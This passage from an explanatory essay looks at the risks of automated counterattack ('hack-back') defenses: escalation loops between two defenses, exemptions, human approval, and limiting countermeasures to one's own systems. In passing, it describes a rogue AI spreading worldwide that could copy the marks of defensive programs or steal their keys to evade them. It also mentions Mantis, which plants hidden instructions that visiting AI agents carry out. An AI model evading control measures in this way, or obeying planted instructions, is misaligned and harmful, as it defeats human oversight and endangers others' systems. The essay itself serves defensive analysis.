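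These operations show that authorities can enter strangers' machines selectively and repair them. But they only weakly support automatic triggers, because investigators had identified the malware and obtained permission before anyone acted. The attacks also came through other victims' machines, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### When two defenses meet

Suppose the company and one of its suppliers install the same defense. Whenever it receives a scan, it adds 10 points to the sender's score and scans the sender's machine to identify it. An attempted break-in adds 50 points. When a machine's score reaches 50, the defense breaks in and disables it. One day, a faulty program on the supplier's machine scans the company once:

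| Event | Company's score for the supplier | Supplier's score for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty program scans the company | 10 | 0 |
| The company scans the supplier to identify it | 10 | 10 |
| The supplier scans the company to identify it | 20 | 10 |
| The company scans the supplier again | 20 | 20 |
| They exchange five more scans | 50 | 40 |
| The company breaks into the supplier's machine | 50 | 90 |
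| The supplier breaks into the company's machine | 100 | 90 |

Both defenses worked as designed and recorded only real scans. The supplier's defense logs only visitors, so it has no record of the faulty program's scan. Each side could therefore produce a log in which the other scanned first.

Ordinary servers can already get into such exchanges. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow studied pairs of servers that answer each other's error messages with more error messages. In an example from NCSC Ireland's *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report*, a single forged message can start an exchange between two DNS servers that continues indefinitely. Those servers only waste capacity, but the company and its supplier would end up with disabled machines.

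BrickerBot is close to a real example of one defense attacking another. According to Radware, a program called Hajime may have been meant to protect devices from botnets, but it spread by scanning, and its scans set off BrickerBot.

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If each copies the other's last move, one accidental hostile move can start a long run of retaliation. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses two remedies that keep the basic strategy. Generosity means sometimes letting a hostile move pass, and contrition means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake.

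Generosity would help the company and its supplier. Eight scans follow the faulty program's mistake before the company strikes. If each defense ignored half the scans it received, at random, the chance of getting that far would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. A criminal could still restart the exchange by forging more scans. Contrition would require the supplier to know that its own program had made the first mistake, but its defense had not recorded that mistake.

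### Exemptions, approval and staying at home

If the company and its supplier had exempted each other's defensive machines, their exchange would have ended after the first scan. This works between organizations that know and trust each other. But the exemption would also cover a hijacked machine, as it would with a penetration tester's listed addresses. Defenders who use decoys also may not want to reveal which machines are theirs.

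Exemptions would be harder to arrange between rival countries. Players in all four RAND groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI, and they suggested setting up a private channel in advance. If both countries released hunter/killer programs, each program would need a way to recognize the other. If the programs used an identifying mark, a rogue AI that copied it would be exempt too. Signed credentials are harder to copy, but the rogue AI might steal the secret key from a hunter/killer that carried it onto a machine the rogue AI controls.

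Human approval would interrupt the exchange between the two companies if the approver called the supplier before allowing a strike. A call to the university might also have saved its machine. Approval is much less useful if the approver only reads the log, which shows five scans from the supplier in the first case and a scan and a decoy request from the university in the second. Finding the truth can take a long time, as it did for the Tor Project. The court approval for Operation Masquerade was a stronger safeguard because the FBI could present evidence and test its commands first, which isn't possible when a defense has to respond within minutes.

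The most reliable fix is for the company to limit countermeasures to its own systems. It could block addresses, close accounts and disconnect its own machines, but would never scan or enter anyone else's. The exchange with the supplier would then never begin, and the framed university would lose only its access to the company's server. A criminal could still frame an honest customer and get them blocked, but the company could lift the block after a phone call.

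This limit has to depend on where a countermeasure takes effect. Mantis sends its hidden instructions from the defender's own server, but the visiting agent carries them out on someone else's machine.

Defenders who stay within their own systems also have less need to know who is attacking. The RAND players identified measures they would take whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Weaver and Ellis likewise recommend patch management, in which owners install a program that receives and applies security updates. These updates reach only machines whose owners have agreed to them, and they can spread faster than a worm because they don't have to search for machines to reach.

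The drawback is that attackers keep control of any machine whose owner does nothing. Many of the router owners in Operation Masquerade probably didn't know that the GRU was using their equipment, so the FBI had to act for them. A rogue AI spreading worldwide would create the same problem in every country, and no single court could authorize a cleanup everywhere. Weaver and Ellis warn that even a government-approved worm could enter another country's computers, and that the country might treat it as an act of war if it did enough damage.
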